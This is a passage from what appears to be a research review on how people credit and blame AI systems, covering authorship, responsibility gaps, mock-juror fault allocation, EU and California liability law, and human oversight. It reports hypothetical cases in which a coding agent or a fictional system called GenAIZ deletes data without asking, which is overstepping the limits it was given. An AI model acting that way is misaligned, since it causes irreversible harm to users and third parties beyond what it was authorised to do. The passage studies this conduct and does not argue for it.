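Participants gave the AI less credit than a human colleague for most contributions. They rated an AI that wrote half the text as a secondary author, but a colleague who did the same as an equal one. The scale in effect splits a fixed amount of credit, so participants kept any credit they withheld from the AI.

Participants gave the AI more credit for writing the whole text unprompted than for doing so on request, whereas for a human colleague this made no reliable difference. An AI that acted on its own got at least as much credit as a person. Similarly, the AI in Carro and Lagnado's bank stories got much more blame for choosing the hack than for carrying out an order. But participants in the credit study had to imagine an AI that writes documents unasked, which one of them said was impossible. People who now leave agents working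 overnight might think differently.

He and colleagues did not measure how much mind participants saw in the AI, but some of the participants' explanations are relevant to it. They mentioned the effort of human partners and of the person using the AI, but never the AI's effort. Others gave reasons that have little to do with minds: the document would not exist if nobody had asked for it, readers need a person to contact, and credit determines who gets paid. One participant in the AI group deliberately judged the AI as they would a colleague, then gave slightly more weight to the human because choosing models and writing prompts is also work.

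The results come from one company, and nearly a third of the participants built, designed or studied generative AI for a living. Participants also judged work they imagined as their own, which may have made it easier to deny credit to a machine than to a colleague.

### Do users exaggerate their own part?

In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues (2026) suspected that creative professionals do this when they describe how they work with AI. They studied 125 interviews, published by the AI company Anthropic in December 2025, in which an AI interviewer questioned designers, writers, musicians and others. Many interviewees described handing large parts of a project to an AI, but when asked who drove the creative decisions, they said they did.

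The researchers first sorted common phrases into those that expressed human agency, such as "I make decisions", and those that expressed AI agency, such as "I use AI". People mostly used AI phrases when they described their working process, and returned to human phrases when they described who was in charge. But the interviewer's questions alone could produce this shift, because someone who has just been asked who makes the decisions will naturally talk about making decisions.

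Comparing the interviews with outside opinion is more informative. Nine experienced creative professionals read 120 of the interviews without the part about who was in charge, and estimated the AI's contribution on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave it an average of 32 for developing the ideas and 24 for authorship. These averages fit the interviewees' claim to have been mostly in control. There were exceptions. One photographer claimed to drive the creative decisions "most of the time", but the judge put the AI's share of both ideas and authorship at 90. Only one judge assessed each field, though, and the design judge gave every AI zero for authorship because the law does not recognise AI as an author. Vintar and colleagues say their results support the hypothesis only weakly.

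*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to label each step of 638 full, real conversations, tracing who introduced each requirement of a task and who carried it out. Users did 75–89% of the work of setting goals and requirements, and the AI did 96–99% of the work of carrying them out. The AI was more likely to shape the small details than the overall direction.

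Ten people then planned a trip with a language model and rated their own and the model's contributions on five-point scales, before and after seeing such a trace. Afterward, they rated their own part in carrying out the work 1.8 points lower and the model's 0.5 points higher, while the rating of their own part in setting the goals rose by 0.2 points. They had mostly been right about who was in charge but had overestimated their share of the work. The size of the change is uncertain because the study had only ten participants and no comparison group that rated the conversation twice without seeing the trace. Kim and colleagues also note that the numbers on the screen may have swayed people.

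People may overestimate their share of work done with AI for reasons other than vanity. Vintar and colleagues point out that people also overestimate their share of work they do with other humans, partly because they remember their own contributions better. A user remembers thinking of the request and choosing between drafts, but sees only the result of the AI's work.

### When people let themselves off

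Self-serving attribution means taking credit for one's successes and blaming one's failures on others or on circumstances. If people do this with AI, they should blame it when their own work with it goes wrong. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, tested this in three preregistered studies with 1,259 participants, comparing how people judge themselves with how they judge someone else who does the same thing.

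In the most informative study, 587 Americans imagined that they or a person named Riley had $10 to divide with a stranger. Before deciding, they or Riley consulted Delphi, an AI that gives moral advice, about keeping $8 and giving away $2. Delphi called this either ethical or unethical. Both answers were real, and the researchers had obtained them with small changes to the question, such as capitalising its first word. Participants then judged the choice on scales from −50 (very bad, or a lot of blame) to 50 (very good, or a lot of praise). Those who read about the selfish choice gave these average ratings:

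| Delphi's advice about keeping $8 | Own choice to keep $8 | Riley's choice to keep $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

Participants judged themselves more leniently than Riley when the AI, Delphi, had approved of the selfish choice, and more harshly when it had disapproved. Delphi's approval worked as an excuse only when participants judged themselves. They rated Riley worse for being selfish with Delphi's approval than against its advice, perhaps because asking a machine for permission seemed like looking for an excuse.

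When the choice was a fair $5 each, participants rated themselves slightly higher than Riley, regardless of what Delphi had said. They shared responsibility with the AI for a selfish choice but kept the credit for a fair one. An engineer whose coding agent recommended the deletion might similarly blame its advice for the lost data and take credit for the overnight repair.

Another of the studies links this bias to perceived mind. Its 391 participants imagined that either they or someone named Alex had chosen a Tesla's driving mode. The car hit a pedestrian in the assertive mode and stopped in time in the calmer one. Participants judged themselves about 3 points more favourably than Alex after the crash and about 2 points more favourably after the safe stop. They also saw more agency in the car when it was theirs (3.9 versus 3.5 on a seven-point scale). Dong and Bocian interpret this as people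 seeing a mind in the machine when they need it to take responsibility. However, they reported the agency difference for both outcomes combined, so it could also mean that people simply think better of a car they imagine owning.

The third study found that the effect extends from oneself to one's group. Participants were more lenient toward a selfish person of their own gender when Delphi had approved the choice, but not when the person had decided alone. The paper appears to print the statistical tests for these two situations in the wrong order, though the averages match the conclusion.

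Dong and Bocian's evidence that people blame the AI is indirect. They didn't ask participants in any of the studies how responsible the AI was. Instead, they measured how participants judged the human and inferred that the AI had taken some of the responsibility. Their analyses also appear to treat each participant's repeated answers as if they came from different people, which would make small differences look more certain than they are. In all three studies, participants only imagined a misdeed, so they had no real money or reputation at stake.

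### When people blame themselves instead

Self-serving attribution sometimes fails, and people take more of the blame because an AI was involved, as in Nyilasy and colleagues' lending stories. In four studies, Huang, Laporte and colleagues (*Falling out with AI-buddies*, 2025) found that people who saw an AI assistant as a partner were more likely to attribute its failures to themselves than people who saw it as a servant.

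Huang and colleagues explain this by self-expansion, in which a person treats a partner's abilities as part of who they are, so the partner's failure feels like their own. The failure also made people feel less capable and less willing to use the assistant again, though reminding them that the AI could learn reduced these effects. A company that markets its AI as a partner may therefore get less blame when the product fails but still lose customers.

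Self-blame also depends on whether people think they could have caught the mistake. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, studied wrong classifications by an AI in high-risk decisions. People blamed each party more when they thought it was obliged and able to prevent the error, as Malle and colleagues' path model predicts. Self-blame was associated with being able to recognise that the classification was wrong, and blame of the AI was indirectly related to seeing a mind in it.

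These results suggest that people need a believable excuse before they shift blame to an AI. Delphi's approval gave them one, while its disapproval removed it and reminded them of the rule they were breaking. Similarly, an engineer who approved a deletion that the coding agent had called safe has an excuse, but one who dismissed the agent's warning does not, and may feel worse than if there had been no agent.

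Seeing a mind in AI can make people judge themselves more or less harshly. In the Tesla stories, people who saw more agency in the car judged the human's part more leniently, but in Kawai and colleagues' money game, people who saw more agency in the robot took more responsibility themselves. This may again be because the car had clearly hit the pedestrian, while the cause of the poor result in the game was unclear.

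### Who signs an AI's proof?

Better records of who did what would correct some of these judgements, but they are not enough to determine how much credit a person deserves. Kim and colleagues also showed two teaching assistants the traces of students who had used a language model for an assignment. The assistants saw much the same pattern of AI use, but for one student, one gave a mark of 0 and the other kept the original 100. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues more generally that a trace cannot determine whether an AI's contribution should reduce someone's professional credit, because that depends on the norms of the setting.

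Mathematicians had to work out such norms quickly in 2026, as AI systems began to solve well-known open problems. In May, an internal model at OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Christoph Riedl, who studies how people work with AI, told Northeastern Global News that it is "increasingly unclear who is contributing to the work and who owns the work". The outlet described the Erdős proof as an extreme case of this uncertainty.

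The paper on the proof listed only "OpenAI" as its author. In *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had told him the whole company had achieved the result, and that it would be wrong to single out the people who wrote the prompts and checked the proof. Fortnow agreed in this case and compared it to the discovery of the Higgs boson, where one paper named a collaboration as its author and listed nearly 3,000 people at the end. He thought OpenAI should do the same if it published the paper formally. A reader of the post called the missing names deceptive marketing before a stock market listing.

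Fortnow thinks a model becomes a tool once a company releases it. If an outsider then uses it to solve an open problem, even with a single prompt, he thinks the outsider should be the author and should disclose the model's role. The developer would need no credit as an author. This rule is practical, but it fits poorly with the idea that credit requires effort or talent. The same model could produce the same proof from the same prompt, yet the author would be the developer before the release and the user after it.

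Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for what it submits, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. This rule makes more sense if authorship is mainly about who answers for the work. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, solves a problem that had been open for decades, how to find the set of links with the smallest total length that connects a network, in time proportional to the network's size. The three researchers accepted responsibility for the work without claiming the matching credit. In an account quoted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI"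 and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

This is close to the pattern that Porsdam Mann and colleagues described. The three researchers put their names on the paper, so readers would have gone to them about any error, but they credited a model with the central ideas, which is the opposite of self-serving attribution. They had good reason to be candid, because colleagues would want to know how the result came about, and falsely claiming such ideas could damage a career. People who write reports at work with an AI face much less scrutiny.

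Anthropic took a different approach on 2 December 2026, when it posted a five-page paper signed by its model Claude. According to the article *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the paper settles a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces by constructing a counterexample. In May, a reader of Fortnow's post had already remarked that Anthropic had announced its own disproof of the Erdős conjecture, "so now we have 'Claude' as an author".

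Signing a paper "Claude" breaks the publishers' rule, but one reason for the rule is weaker here. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, so readers do not have to rely on an author's word that it is correct. Proof checking does not replace declaring conflicts of interest, however, and Anthropic has an obvious one, since Claude is its product and crediting the model advertises the company.

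Perceived mind plays little part in Fortnow's reasoning. He asks who built the model, who has access to it and who can deal with the legal issues, but does not consider whether it understands mathematics. In one of his thought experiments, a researcher writes a paper by email with a student, each apparently doing half the work, and then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back its replies. Fortnow would take the student off the paper, but says it would feel strange to call the researcher the only author.

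## When an AI cannot answer for harm, who takes the blame?

An AI's inability to take responsibility matters more when someone is harmed than when the AI helps write a paper. An AI cannot pay compensation, lose its job or go to prison. If people think it was partly at fault, they have to decide who, if anyone, should take its share of the blame. Philosophers disagree about who deserves that blame. Experiments and reports of past accidents offer evidence about whom people blame in practice.

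### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that sometimes nobody deserves the blame. He starts from the principle that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. Instructions and common knowledge determine who has control over an ordinary product. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that.

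Machines that learn make blame harder to assign. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that remembers which kinds of terrain were easy to cross, and one day drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it gathered on Mars. In another example, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. A system that learns by trial and error inevitably makes errors, and a neural network stores what it has learned in a form nobody can read directly. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, no human has enough control to deserve the blame, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

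The overnight deletion partly fits this description. The developer cannot inspect the model line by line, the deployer cannot foresee every folder the coding agent will encounter, and the user has gone home. Staying to approve each command would defeat the purpose of leaving the agent to work overnight. Matthias makes the same point about a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. The system would be unnecessary if an expert were available to check every result.

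However, people can be careless without being able to predict exactly what will go wrong. An engineer who lets software delete files can see that a backup is wise without knowing which folder the software will choose. In Malle and colleagues' path model, the engineer can be blamed if they should have prevented the loss and could have done so. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings, but treats this as separate from responsibility for a particular error. He adds that there may be no safer machine for the job. That is a reasonable defence for a company that tested its product and warned its customers, but not for one that left out a simple confirmation step. The gap is therefore probably narrower than Matthias suggests, and limited to harm that happens even when everyone takes reasonable care.

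*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be a problem. Societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Matthias later put more emphasis on corporate power, telling The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

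### Can a machine deserve the blame?

There would be no gap in responsibility if the AI itself could deserve the blame. One objection is that blaming a machine is a category mistake, meaning it applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing, like calling a number heavy. On this view, saying a self-driving car "doesn't care" about pedestrians is only a figure of speech. The philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä instead compare a robot, whose goals engineers choose, to a person whom someone has manipulated into wanting to do wrong. They think neither is responsible.

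Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, defend a limited kind of blame for AI, based on what an action reveals about whoever performs it. You learn nothing about someone's character if they step on your foot because they were pushed, but if they do it to hurt you, it is fitting to think of them as cruel and to disapprove. Philosophers call this the attributability sense of blame, and it does not require anger, punishment or a duty to explain oneself.

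Their main example is Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose only goal is to maximise profit. It detects a man lying in a dark, narrow lane, calculates that stopping would cost time and that nobody will find out, and runs him over. A human driver called Travis does the same thing for the same reason, and we would call him ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber is blameworthy too:

1. An agent is blameworthy for an action if the action happened because the agent lacked a desire for what is right or good.
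2. On one leading theory, to desire something for its own sake is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. Many AI systems learn this way, so Tesber can literally desire profit.
3. Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people.
4. The lack of this desire explains the man's death, because Tesber's designers could easily have included it, and Tesber would then have stopped.

The fourth step depends on how realistic the alternative is. A drought can explain why crops failed, but aliens' failure to bring eternal life to Earth cannot, even if the crops would have survived had they brought it. Altehenger and colleagues use the same test to excuse dogs and toddlers, who could not easily have acquired a desire to avoid killing. They reply to Hakli and Mäkelä that Travis would still be ruthless if evil neuroscientists had made him so.

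This reply succeeds only because they defend such a limited kind of blame. They leave open whether an AI could ever deserve punishment, and they agree that society still needs ways to compensate victims. A customer who has lost records probably wants an explanation or money, and disapproving of the software provides neither. The fourth step also gives us a reason to blame the humans, because if Tesber's designers could easily have made it avoid killing people, they had the capacity to prevent the death.

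The argument also covers only some failures. The coding agent might be blameworthy in this sense if it recognised the customer's records and deleted them because it wanted only to finish the repair. If it mistook them for temporary files, the deletion would not show indifference to the customer.

### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

In many American negligence cases, jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault, and the judge uses these percentages to calculate compensation. An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot receive a share. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested what happens to the fault that people would otherwise assign to the AI.

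The mock jurors were 199 US adults with at least a bachelor's degree. After training in what counts as legal fault, each juror judged two of four cases involving GenAIZ, a fictional AI system, and a $100,000 loss. In one case, which resembles our overnight deletion, a restaurant owner asks GenAIZ to fix his slow website without mentioning that a neighbour's shop also keeps data on the server. GenAIZ finds the server full, assumes that orders more than a week old no longer matter, and deletes them without asking. Most of the deleted orders belong to the neighbour, who had ignored two emails recommending a free backup.

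Jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three. Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) had given the AI some fault in at least one case.

Jurors assigned the AI some fault far more often when it had contributed directly to the harm. They did so in about 37% of judgements in the data-loss case, compared with under 10% in a case where GenAIZ drew up a safe diet plan and the victim hurt himself by adding a fast that a friend had suggested. One juror gave GenAIZ 65% of the fault for the data loss and the deployer none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but said that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

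In another case, an author emails his unpublished novel to some friends, and one of them uploads it to GenAIZ for feedback. The deployer trains its model on the upload, other users extract passages from the model and post them online, and the publisher cancels the author's book deal. Three jurors divided the fault in exactly the same way at first, but differently once they could no longer blame the AI:

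| | Author (victim) | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror who gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror who scaled up the other shares | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror who shifted fault to the author and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Dividing each remaining share by 85%, the total without the AI, gives the second juror's answer. For example, 10 divided by 0.85 is about 12. This juror's view of how the humans compared did not change. The third juror changed the comparison by giving the author and the user more than scaling would, and by lowering the deployer's share even though its product had leaked the novel.

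These differences could cost the author a lot of money. Suppose the user cannot pay and the law makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. The author would then collect $55,000 from the deployer under the first juror's division, $47,000 under the second's and $30,000 under the third's.

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when any of the AI's share goes to someone other than the deployer. This happened in 71 of the 97 judgements that had given the AI some fault (73%). The leaked blame went to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. But this count includes jurors who simply scaled up everyone's share, as the second juror did.

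In 26 of 95 judgements (27%), the victim or user received more of the fault than scaling explains, which is the better measure of a real shift. The 95 exclude two judgements that had given the AI all the fault. The researchers ignored differences of up to one point, or up to a tenth of the AI's original share if that was larger. Even 27% may be too high, because some jurors may have changed their minds for other reasons. To find out, the researchers would need a comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI included both times.

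Whether the deployer should take all of the AI's share is a separate, moral question. Nguyen and colleagues give one argument that it should, based on employment law. An employer is generally liable for an employee's entire share of the fault as well as its own. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer liable for 64%. If the coding agent counts as the deployer's employee, the deployer should take the agent's share too. But the agent works under the engineer's instructions, so the engineer could equally count as its employer.

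The mock jurors gave little sign that they were trying to get the victim more money. In a final round, the researchers taught them how fault affects compensation, and some learned rules with a cut-off, such as one under which a victim who is at least 50% at fault gets nothing. Jurors moved their fault ratings across the relevant cut-off in only 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 among those whose rules had no cut-off. Those who did so and gave a reason usually cited the facts, not the money. One juror lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to qualify for compensation, and gave essentially the same explanation as before.

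### Did jurors blame the AI because they saw a mind in it?

At the end of the study, jurors rated the agency and experience of AI systems. The fault they had assigned to the AI barely correlated with either rating (.12 for agency and .11 for experience), and both correlations could be due to chance. The equivalent correlations in Joo's first study were roughly three times as large.

Nguyen and colleagues asked jurors about the AI systems they use in daily life, whereas Joo's participants rated the AI in the story they were judging. A juror could see little mind in an everyday chatbot but still think GenAIZ chose to delete the orders. The jurors' ratings of experience also varied little, because 66% gave the lowest possible answer to both questions about feeling. Nguyen and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence that a general tendency to see minds in AI does not strongly predict who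 blames an AI, but weak evidence about the effect of seeing a mind in a particular system.

### The moral crumple zone

When a machine fails, the human operator closest to it may take the blame despite having had only limited control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Here, though, the human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

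Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency cooling pumps, and a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed "human error". But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the tank that operators used to estimate it gave them false information. Managers had also put up with a recurring fault in the pipes for weeks.

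When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, news reports similarly focused on the pilots. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, which disabled the autopilot. One pilot wrongly raised the nose, and the plane began to stall. When its angle became too extreme, the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning came back, as if the correction were wrong. The manufacturer knew about the sensor problem and had started to replace the parts, but had not yet replaced them on this plane.

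The operators in both cases made serious mistakes and deserved some of the blame. Elish argues that the blame was out of proportion to their control, and that terms like "human error" rarely refer to the system's designers. But three or four famous accidents cannot show how often this happens. Elish also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses and reports blamed the computer and its manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case before it became public. Operators may therefore be most at risk of unfair blame when an accident makes headlines immediately and it looks as though they could have stopped it.

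Several experiments in earlier sections support Elish's account, including the lending stories in which people held an employee more responsible when their teammate was an AI. People can blame the human in this way without seeing a mind in the machine. In Elish's cases, the operators took the blame because people thought the technology had worked properly. The public may ask why the engineer went home if it thinks of the coding agent as a reliable tool, but it may be more forgiving towards the engineer if it thinks of the agent as a colleague with a mind of its own.

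The mock jurors sometimes shifted fault to the victim, who had not operated the AI, and Elish's idea does not cover that risk. The cases made this easy because every victim had done something careless, such as ignoring emails about backups. Jurors would probably assign less fault to a victim who had not been careless.

### Does the company benefit?

Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that consumers judged a company less harshly when an algorithm made a harmful error than when a person did, partly because they saw less agency in the algorithm. The company lost this advantage when the algorithm seemed human.

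That seems to conflict with Joo's finding that the company's share of the blame fell when an AI had a human profile, but the share fell only when participants divided a fixed total. Opinions of a company have no such limit. If customers think of an AI as something like an employee, they can think worse of both the AI and the company that uses it.

Making an AI seem human is therefore a poor way for a company to protect its reputation. It could still help in court, where jurors do divide a fixed total of fault, if they see the AI as independent of its maker. The juror who assigned the deployer no fault for the data loss reasoned this way. Another juror, who could no longer blame the AI, assigned the AI's share to the company that made it.

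### What the law allows

California has restricted the most direct form of this argument since 1 January 2026. *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from defending themselves by claiming that it "autonomously caused the harm". EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes this as a rule for businesses, but the text covers any such defendant, so it would also apply to our engineer. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

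The rule still lets defendants present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The deployer of the coding agent cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected the deletion. This resembles Matthias's argument about control. The deployer can also blame a careless user or a victim who kept no backup, so the law does not prevent the shifts of blame that Nguyen and colleagues found.

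The European Union, by contrast, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends this rule to software placed on the market from 9 December 2026. That date is one day earlier than in the original text, which the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May. The directive's preamble says that providers of AI systems should count as manufacturers, and that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

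This largely answers Matthias on compensation, though not on moral blame. The victim has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, not that anyone could have predicted the machine's action. If either is too difficult to prove for technical reasons, a court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to discover the defect. Courts will have to decide how far that exception applies to an AI whose makers knew that it might behave unpredictably.

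Under the directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. A mistake by a third party, such as the user, does not reduce what a liable company owes the victim, so the deployer could not pay the customer less because the engineer had been careless. The victim's own fault can still reduce the payment. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar rule for the United States, under which a victim could claim the full amount from any careless deployer or user of generative AI. They acknowledge that this would not help when jurors shift the AI's share of the blame to the victim alone.

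The directive might not cover the overnight deletion, because it covers the loss of data, such as family photographs, only for individuals who did not use the data for professional purposes. A business that lost its order history could not claim, nor could the shop owner in the mock jurors' case. Businesses would have to rely on a contract or other national laws, and a negligence claim would again require a court to decide which human or company was at fault.

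## What does mind attribution do to human oversight?

Human oversight is meant to prevent harm from AI, or at least stop it from recurring, whereas liability rules decide who pays after the harm is done. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when something needs correcting. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

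Oversight involves noticing an error, finding its cause and correcting that cause. After the overnight deletion, the engineer has to notice that the customer's records are missing. They then have to work out whether the loss came from a vague instruction, an overly broad permission or the model misreading a folder, and fix whichever it was. Restoring the records from a backup repairs the damage but leaves the cause in place.

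Seeing a mind in the coding agent could interfere with each task. An engineer who thinks the agent understands the project may skim its morning report. Freire and colleagues warn that seeing a system as humanlike can bias how people interpret its outputs. "The agent was careless" also sounds like a complete explanation, so the engineer may never check the permissions. They may then tell the agent to be more careful, as they would a colleague, when removing its permission to delete files would work better. These are predictions, and researchers have tested the one about noticing errors far more than the other two.

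### Does a humanlike description make people check less?

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed how people thought about language models and then observed how they used one. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

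| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions or free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The companion video raised ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point each. The increase remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. The machine and tool videos did not reliably change how much mind people saw. Although the companion video led people to see more of a mind, they trusted the models' outputs less than people who watched the tool video did (4.31 versus 4.77).

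In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new participants, who also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Separately, half contradicted themselves, for example by recommending diving tours after mentioning a complete ban on diving.

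Participants chose the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time. The figure was 77% after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% with no video. Chance could easily explain these differences. The companion video made people see more of a mind but did not make them noticeably more reliant on the model.

The machine video reduced agreement with Theta only when Theta contradicted itself. Across all groups, participants agreed with 85% of its consistent answers and 62% of its inconsistent ones. Among those who watched the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%, a reliably larger drop (p = .004). Perceived mind probably doesn't explain this, because the video had not lowered it. Learning how a model produces text may have given viewers a reason to expect contradictions.

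Greater caution about contradictions also doesn't necessarily catch more errors. By design, Theta's inconsistent answers were right as often as its consistent ones, and participants got about 45% of the questions right in both cases. Outside the laboratory, inconsistent answers are probably wrong more often than consistent ones, so the experiment may understate the value of noticing a contradiction. The participants were also unlike most professional overseers, since the researchers excluded anyone who used language models more than twice a week.

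### Intelligence matters more than consciousness

The companion video did not increase reliance, but people who rated language models' cognitive capacities higher agreed with Theta more often. Each extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreement, equivalent to a rise from 75% agreement to about 78%. Ratings of emotional capacities did not reliably predict agreement.

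Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found a similar pattern in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. In the summer of 2024, they asked 410 US adults to judge which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After answering, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from people who had done the task earlier, and it was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were on their own. When the advice conflicted with their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

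People who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT, such as memory, planning and reasoning, were more likely to switch to its advice, while those who saw more capacity for feeling were somewhat less likely to. Belief that ChatGPT is conscious had a weak negative correlation with taking its advice (−.10), with strong evidence against a positive one. Yet people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (correlation of .25). Overseers' stated trust in a system may therefore be a poor guide to how closely they check it.

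These links are correlations. Good past experiences with ChatGPT may lead someone both to think it intelligent and to follow its advice. Relying on an AI is also not a failure in itself. Gaube and colleagues say that good oversight means accepting sound outputs as well as catching bad ones, and someone who rejects everything does only the second. In the population task, switching left accuracy unchanged at 63%, because the advice was no more accurate than the people receiving it.

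Still, both studies link reliance to perceived agency, not perceived experience. If that link is causal, reminding overseers that a chatbot has no feelings would do little to make them check its work, and they would instead need to know where its reasoning fails.

### When the AI is an "employee"

Many overseers review an AI's work inside an organisation, where its official role may influence them more than a video would. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. Some managers read that the drafts came from an AI tool, some from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and some from a human employee called Alex, but the documents were identical across the three groups.

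Across the whole sample, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no reliable effect on review quality, requests for a further review or whom managers held accountable. It did have an effect among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 23% of managers said their organisations listed AI agents this way.

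| Outcome, for managers with AI agents on the chart | AI tool | Change when called an AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review (0–1) | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for a further review when doing so could cost them money | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points |

The accuracy score combines how many errors a manager caught with how many of the flagged passages were errors. Calling the author a human employee did not lower the score, so managers were not checking less carefully just because a subordinate had done the work.

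BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from the consulting firm where several of the researchers work, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but leaves out that the overall effect was close to zero. If 23% of the 813 managers also had AI agents on their organization charts, only about 60 of them saw each label. The 18% difference could be due to chance in a subgroup that small, although Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided managers by AI use, industry or company size. Their paper is a preliminary draft.

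The label also described a role, which is different from a mind. Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers treat a tool's draft as their own work but see mistakes in an employee's draft as the employee's responsibility. The descriptions also said that managers had only recently started using the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Six months without a serious problem might justify a lighter check, though the human Alex had been on the team just as long.

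The extra requests for review may have been sensible. The researchers rewarded managers who asked for a review after catching fewer than half of the errors and penalised those who asked after catching most of them, so managers who suspected they had done badly had good reason to ask.

### Finding the cause and correcting it

Errors are harder to trace when several AI systems contribute to a result and the result appears only at the end. Parakh and Feigh created this situation in a naval battle game for *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026). Players had five aircraft and up to seven minutes. Once a minute, DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft to send to protect the player's carrier, and OffenseAI recommended how many to send against the enemy's. The player then decided. The researchers analysed six games from each of 26 players.

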